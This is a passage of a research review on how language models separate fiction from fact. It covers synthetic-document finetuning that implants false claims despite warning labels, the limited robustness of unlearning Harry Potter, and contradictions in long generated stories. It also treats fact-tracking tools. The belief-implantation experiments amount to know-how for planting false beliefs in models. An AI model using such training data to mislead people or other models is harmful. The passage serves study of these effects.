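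One component of such a probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent implausible implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals. That would be the kind of marker canon facts need. But another component responded to how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages. So the probe may have picked up the documents' style rather than any doubt about their content.

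### Labels that training ignores

Slocum and colleagues found that putting a disclaimer at the start of the documents didn't stop a model from treating them as true. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this result with much more emphatic warnings.

Researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents presenting each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the content was false and nobody should believe it. They trained a separate model on each claim, asked it 50 questions, and counted how often it answered as if the claim were true. The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

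| Documents used in training | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents presenting the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Documents with corrections that give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings made almost no difference, even when they came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. But the model could interpret the warnings, since it treated the claims as true in only 15.3% of its answers when the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead of the training data.

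In the condition most relevant to fiction, Mayne and colleagues replaced the warnings with other labels, one of which described the claims as fictional. They tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which treated the claims as true in 12.0% of answers before training and in more than 97% afterwards for every label they tried. A model that learned canon only from texts of this kind would presumably come to treat Hogwarts as real.

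A denial inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked far better. The remaining 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. Repeated training on the denial had linked his name to the word "dentist", much as words in a prompt become more likely answers without any change of belief.

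Training probably explains the difference between the two kinds of denial. A model trained on an article about Sheeran's victory learns to make the article's words more likely. It could learn to do this only when a warning comes first, but it can also fit the article by making Sheeran's victory more likely everywhere. When the sentence itself contains "did not win", the model has to predict the denial too.

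Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn the conditional solution, using the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the smaller model on the documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The model predicted similar documents as well as one trained without the questions, but still denied that the eruption had happened. When they continued training on the documents alone, the model soon began to treat the eruption as real.

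The weights can therefore hold a detailed false account and mark it as false, but this training doesn't keep them in that state. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards representing claims as true, meaning that training tends to make the model treat the claims as true even though treating them as false would fit the documents equally well. They don't establish where the bias comes from.

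### Why Hogwarts didn't become real

These results make it puzzling that Qwen3-8B can label Hogwarts correctly. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, implanted claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The Harry Potter books alone contain about a million words and present magic as real throughout.

The simplest explanation is that models also train on many reviews, encyclopedia articles and interviews that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films. "Hogwarts is a fictional school" makes a claim and labels it as fiction in the same sentence, which is where labels work. Mayne and colleagues have described an informal test of this idea that isn't in their paper. When half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, the model almost never accepted the more outlandish claims. This gives the explanation some support,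 but they reported the result from memory, and the test used explicit denials rather than the mixture of novels and commentary that models actually train on.

A model might also recognize fiction from its content. Wizards and dragons appear together in many texts that other texts describe as fiction, so a model can more easily link a new story about them to fiction than a report that a singer won a race. An informal observation supports this. The researchers trained another large model, Kimi K2.5, on documents in which an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023, with no warnings that the claim was false. Asked about major events there that year, the model often recalled the earthquake while reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researchers now suspect that the training was too weak in these runs, so the model may not have learned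 the claim firmly.

If this explanation is right, a false claim in a proper short story would do less harm than the same claim in a news report labeled "fiction". The experiments with labels can't settle this, because their documents presented the claims as fact and the label came from outside. A direct test would train one model on short stories that put the tower in Rome and another on labeled news reports that do the same, keep the number of mentions equal, and ask each model where the real tower is.

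Original training also mixes fiction with many other kinds of text. If one document puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and thousands of others put it in Paris, a model will predict them better by learning which contexts call for which city than by making "Rome" more likely everywhere. The corrections in Mayne and colleagues' experiment supplied a little of this contrasting evidence and more than halved the belief rate. There is less such evidence for Hogwarts itself, because few texts describe a real school that contradicts it, though many contradict the existence of magic.

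Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept a false fact only if it appeared in a labelled field in the prompt. When they trained on documents alone, the model often went along with false facts even when the field was missing, at a rate of 0.56 with the gentlest of three training settings and 0.77 with the strongest. They therefore added ordinary questions, answered as the original model would answer them, to show it how to behave without the field. By analogy, a model may learn to confine magic to stories partly because it also reads so much text without magic.

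Mayne and colleagues got a cleaner result in another short experiment, which they left out of the paper. They placed a paragraph describing the claim before each document and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model learned none of the claim, although it still trained on the whole document. Presumably it could use the paragraph to predict the document, so prediction depended less on storing the claim. Something similar may happen when a model trains on the later parts of a novel, because the earlier chapters already establish most of what it needs to predict the next line.

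Two other explanations have less support. Models might learn to discount unreliable sources, but when Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous real ones, believable invented ones or none at all, the models learned the claims equally well. Models might also learn a general rule for texts with warnings after training on enough such texts. Mayne and colleagues tested this on a small scale and got mixed or negative results.

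The training method could matter too. These experiments adjust only a small set of added weights, while original training adjusts all of the model's weights. Varying the size of the added set made little difference, but full training could still give a different result. It is also unclear how much of the ability to label fiction comes from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

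Natural examples are hard to interpret because the relevant texts rarely appear without other texts that repeat the same claims. Mayne and colleagues looked at retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with a short notice at the top. In some rough early tests, a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about its subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper. The model may have learned the finding from copies without the notice, so the notice may not be at fault. Still, the result illustrates how a model can associate a label with a work without applying it to the work's claims. A model could similarly identify the Harry Potter books as fiction and still learn a mistaken detail about London from them.

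### Removing Harry Potter

If canon facts were stored separately in the weights, it should be possible to remove one universe without changing anything else. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget Harry Potter. They replaced the distinctive content in text about the universe with generic content, then trained the model further on the result.

GPT-4 gave each model a Familiarity score by rating how closely its continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the books' universe. The new model scored 77% lower than the original with little decline in its general abilities, so its knowledge of the universe appeared to be gone.

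Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the new model kept most of the knowledge. They suspected that Familiarity favored the method, because a high score requires the names and terms that the training taught the model to avoid. So they used GPT-4 to write trivia questions about the books. The new model did only slightly worse than the original on questions with two options, and better on questions that needed a short answer in its own words.

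Using probes, Lynch and colleagues could also read the correct answers to the easier questions from the new model's activations as accurately as from the original's. The training had evidently changed how the model continued a passage much more than what it could answer about Hogwarts. Still, it lowered Familiarity more than telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing of Harry Potter did.

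The training also affected subjects that Eldan and Russinovich had not meant to remove. Lynch and colleagues wrote passages about related topics and found marked drops in Familiarity for several of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The production of the films is real history, so the attempt to remove facts about the fictional world had also interfered with the model's knowledge of the real one.

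If the model stored fiction in one part of its weights and reality in another, the damage should have reached other invented worlds, such as Narnia, before it reached facts about film studios. The drops fit better with storage by subject, in which a character, the actor who played him and their films are stored in many of the same weights, whether they are real or fictional. A marker could still distinguish characters from actors, as one does in Qwen3-8B for Darth Vader and Alec Guinness.

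But the evidence for shared storage is weaker than it looks. The same names occur in texts about the books and texts about the films, so a model that has learned to avoid those names will write worse continuations of both, whether or not it stores the two sets of facts together. Lynch and colleagues also measured these side effects with Familiarity, the score that had made the canon facts seem lost when the model could still answer questions about them, so the facts about the films may have survived too.

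## Why do models drift out of an invented world or mix it with another?

Suppose a language model writes a novel about Mara. The first chapter puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but in chapter 20 Mara crosses the Seine to reach it, as if it were in Paris. The same model may have answered every question about the tower correctly when the story was three sentences long. Its mistake in the novel could have at least three causes.

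The model may have failed to retrieve the story fact. If nothing in its activations indicated Rome when it wrote the sentence, it would probably have chosen the river that usually goes with the tower. Or it may have retrieved both Rome and the learned fact, Paris, but Paris had more influence on the next word. The model could also use a fact from another invented world. If the user had earlier asked for a different story with the tower in Madrid, Mara might cross the Manzanares instead.

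Some of these causes can produce the same sentence, but they differ in other ways.

| Cause | Likely error about the tower | Is the key's location at risk too? | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't retrieve the story fact | The Seine, or no river at all | Yes | Repeating the fact just before the model needs it |
| The learned fact won | The Seine | No, because no learned fact competes with it | Weakening the learned answer inside the model |
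| The model used another world's fact | The Manzanares | Only if the other story also has a key | Stating which story the question concerns |

If a reminder works, that doesn't prove the model had failed to retrieve the story fact, because the reminder may have strengthened a fact the model had already retrieved. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating a false fact twice made Pythia models follow it more often even in very short prompts, where the fact should be easy to retrieve.

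Whether an answer counts as drift depends on which world it is meant to describe. Liu, Gangal and Feng (2025) imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which is true of reality but contradicts the passage. Someone who wanted a summary of the passage might call this a hallucination, the usual term for a false or unsupported statement by a model, but someone who wanted to post Holmes a letter would find it helpful.

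### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models contradict themselves in stories, using 2,000 prompts that ask for 8,000 to 10,000 words each. Another model, o4-mini, searched each story for contradictions and had to quote both conflicting passages. GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520. Most errors concerned factual details or the order and timing of events, and the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to a story's length.

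The true rates are probably higher, because Li and colleagues' method found 55.0% of the 1,000 errors planted in 200 test stories. Two professional web novelists found 17.1%, so ordinary readers would probably miss most of these contradictions too.

The choice of judge may matter even more. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) adapted the same benchmark and found about 5.4 errors per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5.6 Luna. That is nearly 50 times the rate for GPT-5, an older model. Models are unlikely to have become so much worse, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies detected errors. Their figures can be used to compare systems within one study, but not to estimate how often models contradict themselves.

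Wan and Chen also noticed that judges miss more errors in longer texts. For an early version of their own system, the number of errors per word seemed to fall by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in a text that long. So they asked the judge to report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking those words against everything before them.

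If failed retrieval is a common cause, contradictions should tend to appear far from the facts they contradict. Li and colleagues found that contradictions about geography appeared, on average, 31.0% of the story's length away from the original fact, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For slips in the narrator's point of view, the average was only 4.7%. But stories may mention their setting less often than their point of view. Correct mentions of the setting would then be just as far apart, and the study didn't measure those distances.

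Li and colleagues also looked at how uncertain two Qwen3 models were when they made errors. They used entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probabilities over more possible next tokens:

> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. Average entropy was 12% higher in the erroneous passages than in the whole text for the larger model, and 19% higher for the smaller one. Li and colleagues suggest having the model check its facts when entropy is high.

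If a model is uncertain when it contradicts an invented world, that fits a failure to retrieve the world's details better than interference from a strong learned fact, since a model that had recalled "Paris" from training might be quite confident in it. However, contradictions often involve names, dates and places, which are harder to predict than most words even when the model gets them right. A fairer test would compare the model's uncertainty on contradictions with its uncertainty on correct details of the same kind.

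### A break that the model registers and then overlooks

A model can register a contradiction when it occurs and still fail to report it later. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of reading. In one pair, the incoherent story describes Mary as a vegetarian and later has her order a cheeseburger. The coherent story changes only the earlier passage, so that her order no longer conflicts with it.

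All six models tested (7 to 72 billion parameters) assigned a lower probability to the critical sentence in the incoherent stories. A probe at the end of that sentence distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy. At the end of the story, accuracy fell to between 60% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two largest models retained the most information, at 82% each, while some of the small ones were close to chance.

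The models' own judgements were worse. Llama 3.1 70B separated the stories most clearly, giving the coherent ones an average of 6.47 on a seven-point scale of coherence and the incoherent ones 4.61. Qwen2.5-7B's averages were 6.63 and 6.61. Asking for a true-or-false judgement of whether each story was coherent didn't help. Having the models reason in writing didn't reliably solve the problem either, partly because they sometimes treated harmless details as problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, described it as a bit odd that a man who goes for walks also does other workouts.

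De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker signal at the end. The model may lose the information as it reads on, or the information may stay at the cheeseburger sentence, where attention heads could still retrieve it. We'd expect the second if models keep no running state of the world. A request to rate a story's coherence mentions neither Mary's diet nor her lunch, so it may give those heads little to match. In either case, a learned fact can't be the cause, because the training data contains nothing about what this Mary eats.

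The probe may also detect only that the cheeseburger is unexpected. Good stories contain many unexpected events that contradict nothing, so a model could represent the order as unexpected without connecting it to Mary's diet. The stories in this set don't show whether the probe detects a contradiction or only an unexpected event, and with only 50 stories, small differences in accuracy mean little.

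*Finding Flawed Fictions*, by Ahuja and colleagues, tests for that connection directly using plot holes. In the easier task, a model only decides whether a story has a continuity error. In the harder one, it must also identify a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicts. If a story has no error, the model gets full credit for recognizing that, so always answering "no error" scores about 50% on both tasks. The table compares several models, all since replaced, on a set of short stories and a set of longer ones averaging about 2,700 words.

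| | Short: error or not | Short: with location | Long: error or not | Long: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| English undergraduates | 76% | 68% | | |

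On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched nine undergraduates, who each judged part of a sample of 50. On the long stories, it scored lower at locating errors than it would have by always answering that there were none. More reasoning mostly did not help. When o3-mini's reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, its score for locating errors in the short stories fell from 52% to 47%. Models often settled on a wrong suspicion early and then kept arguing for it.

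Comparing sentences two at a time isn't enough to find errors in a story. A program that compared every pair of sentences in a short story scored 4% when it also had to locate the error, because it flagged many sentences that only seem to conflict, such as two that put the key in different boxes at different times. The undergraduates tended instead to overlook errors.

### Keeping the facts outside the model

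If models drift because they fail to retrieve facts from a long text, a separate list of those facts should help. Because a story's facts change, the list must show when each one is true. *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds such a list for story outlines. A language model splits each event into facts that must be true before it and facts that are true after it, and the program records the period for which each fact is valid.

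| Event | Must hold before | Holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mara puts the key in the red box | Mara has the key | The key is in the red box |
| 2. Teo moves the key to the blue box | The key is in the red box | The key is in the blue box |
| 3. Mara takes the key out of the red box | The key is in the red box | Mara has the key |

After the first event, the program records that the key is in the red box from time 1 onwards. The second event contradicts this, but it comes later, so the program ends the earlier fact at time 2 instead of reporting an error. The third event is a real mistake, because it requires the key to be in the red box when an earlier event has put it in the blue one. The program reports a contradiction between two incompatible facts if:

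> l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ r₁ ≤ r₂

The later event requires one fact to be true from l₁ to r₁, and the earlier event established another that is true from l₂ to r₂. Here the third event requires the key to have been in the red box from time 1, when Mara put it there, to time 3. But the key has been in the blue box since time 2, with no recorded end. The condition becomes 1 ≤ 2 ≤ 3 ≤ ∞, so the program flags the third event.

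Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 90 outlines of 39 events each. GPT-4 read each outline and graded the flagged contradictions from 1 to 5, with higher scores for clearer ones. The contradictions GPT-4 flagged using the method averaged 3.13, compared with 2.86 for those it flagged by reading the whole outline. On a separate set of documents, the method raised the share of contradictions that GPT-4o mini detected from 5.6% to 62.8%, but the share of flagged contradictions that were real fell from 89.3% to 52.7%.

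The dates seem to have contributed little, although Lyu and colleagues describe the tracking step as critical. When they treated every fact as permanently valid, the average grade fell only from 2.39 to 2.36. Breaking events into explicit facts made a larger difference. GPT-4 assigned the grades, which may be unreliable, but Lyu and colleagues used them because they couldn't get consistent labels from people.

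Wan and Chen applied a similar idea to writing. Their system, NSTAgent, plans a story and then writes it one chapter at a time. The prompt for each chapter includes the plan and a structured list of facts, but none of the earlier chapters. The list records each character's current location, knowledge, possessions and condition. It also records past events that could matter later and anything the story has yet to resolve, such as a planted clue that still needs explaining. The model updates the list after every chapter and can search or reread earlier chapters if the list isn't enough.

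The table shows the number of contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of about that length.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one go | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Facts stored as a graph (DOME, an earlier system) | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| Summary rewritten after each chapter | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Structured list (NSTAgent) | 6.4 | 6.8 |

The structured list helped DeepSeek considerably, but for GPT-5.6 Luna it was no better than a summary. Wan and Chen report that with DeepSeek, the list kept its advantage over summaries up to 100,000 words, without a noticeable decline in consistency. DOME did worse than no external memory. Its software matches names to choose which facts to give the model, so it may leave out a relevant one.

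Rewriting a summary can also cause drift. A detail that seems minor in chapter 2 may disappear from the summary before it matters in chapter 20, and exact facts can change from one version to the next. If the summary omits the tower's location in the story and the earlier chapters are no longer in the prompt, the model cannot retrieve that location.

### When the real world takes over

Models sometimes misjudge a story even when the relevant text is short and close at hand. Ahuja and colleagues found that models reported magical events in fairy tales as plot holes. A reader who knows the genre accepts that animals talk or that a spell puts a castle to sleep. A model that labels such events as plot holes has applied a real-world fact that the story suspends. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a learned fact can override a story's rules even in a short text.

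De Langis and colleagues also found that the probes were generally better at detecting events that don't suit a story's setting, such as rain in a desert or old jeans at a formal restaurant, than characters acting against an established trait, as Mary does. Human readers of the original stories showed no such difference, taking about 1.97 seconds over the critical sentence in one kind of story and 1.91 in the other. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge of deserts and restaurants than on what a story has established about a person.

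They also cite perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a sentence is to the model, which rose by a larger amount when the conflict was with the setting. But the sentences about the setting were less predictable to begin with. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity on the original stories rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for conflicts with a trait and from 16.0 to 31.3 for conflicts with a setting, nearly doubling in both cases. The probes are therefore the better evidence. If the tendency is real, models should have more trouble with a fantasy desert where it rains every day, but this study didn't test that.

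In an earlier study, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested whether models have a stable enough picture of reality to change parts of it for a story. They gave nine models 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fictional claims, and asked about each one in five ways. In one version the user believed the statement and in another the user disbelieved it, so a consistent model should agree with only one of them. GPT-3 often agreed with both. Only GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model, zephyr-7b-alpha, had a fairly stable picture of reality.

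Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for 500-word stories in which a given statement was true. The stories built on fictional statements all had the same plot: unicorns don't exist until somebody goes deep into the jungle and finds one. No story took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals.

They took the repetition as a sign that the models have no picture of the world to alter. It could also reflect habit, because discovery is a common plot and these stories did make the statement true by the end. The questions have a similar weakness, since a model that agrees with whatever the user believes will look inconsistent even if its knowledge is stable. Still, the stories suggest that these models, all from 2023, defaulted to the real world and added the invented fact as an exception. In a longer story of that kind, facts learned in training would have many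 chances to reappear.

### When the fact comes from another world

Ahuja and colleagues also had models retell classic fairy tales in a modern setting. In one kind of error, a horse talks to its owner, as it did in the original, and nobody in the modern story reacts. The model failed to adapt a fact to the new world, and that fact came from the fairy tale rather than from anything the model had learned about real horses. The researchers' best detector flagged continuity errors in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 14% of the originals. The detector makes mistakes, so the increase is more informative than the exact rates. The increase covers continuity errors of every kind, not only facts carried over from the original.

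Other cases are harder to classify. In an example from Li and colleagues, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone and posts on Instagram. The model may have mixed two periods of London's history, or it may have defaulted to the present.

*WET*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats such errors as a failure in their own right, called world misattribution. A "world" here can be a fictional universe, a timeline or a set of documents that the model should follow. The paper's method, World Entropy Tethering, intervenes while the model is running and doesn't retrain it:

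1. A probe checks chosen points in the prompt for uncertainty about which world the model should follow. High entropy at those points is a warning that the model may drift.
2. A separate model, trained with a technique called conditional score matching, describes the geometry of the activations that belong to each world. The method uses this to find "tethering heads", the attention heads that can keep the activations in the region of the right world.
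3. If the uncertainty is high enough, the method rescales those heads. Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

In general, a conditional score is a direction:

> s(x, w) = ∇ₓ log p(x | w)

Here x is an activation, w is a world, and p(x | w) is how common that activation is when the model is dealing with that world. The score points towards activations that are more typical of w. In the story of Mara, it would show which way to move an activation that has begun to look like one from another story.

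In the experiments, a linear probe could decode which world the model was dealing with, and hallucinations tended to follow measurable departures from the target world's region. The method reduced hallucination rates by up to 22.4% without making the writing worse. How much this matters depends on the starting rate. If the reduction is relative to the original rate, a model that hallucinated in 40% of its answers would still do so in about 31%.

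Being able to decode a label for the fictional world from a model doesn't establish that the model stores its facts separately by world, or that it drifts because it retrieves facts from the wrong one. Fictional universes have their own vocabularies, so a probe could tell Harry Potter from *Star Wars* by detecting words about wands or spaceships. The probe would then be detecting the topic of the text, which the model could represent however it stored its facts.

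Even a label that does represent the world might not affect which facts the model retrieves. De Langis and colleagues' probes could usually separate coherent stories from incoherent ones at the point where coherence broke, yet some of the same models gave both kinds almost the same ratings. Similarly, a drift in the activations before an error may not have caused the error, because an ambiguous prompt could cause both.

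Rescaling attention heads is stronger evidence because it changes the model's output. But it could reduce hallucinations even if the model doesn't sort facts by world. Jin and colleagues found heads that mostly copy answers from the prompt. Amplifying such heads would make a model follow the prompt's story more closely, even if the heads carried no information about worlds.

Testing whether the label guides retrieval would require worlds that share their vocabulary. A prompt could contain two stories about Mara, one with the tower in Rome and the other with it in Madrid, followed by a question about the first. If changing only the label switched the answer from "Rome" to "Madrid", the model would be using the label to choose which story's facts to retrieve, much as it uses binding tags for characters. If the model only became less certain, or answered "Paris", the label would have some influence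 but wouldn't select between the stories' facts.

A model may not need a separate marker of the fictional world to recall many canon facts. The name "Hogwarts" is enough to retrieve facts about a school of magic because it belongs to one universe. A name that several worlds share is more ambiguous. Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes sends telegrams, while the Holmes of some modern retellings carries a phone. A model asked to continue a Victorian Holmes story has learned about both versions, and only the surrounding text can indicate which one to use.
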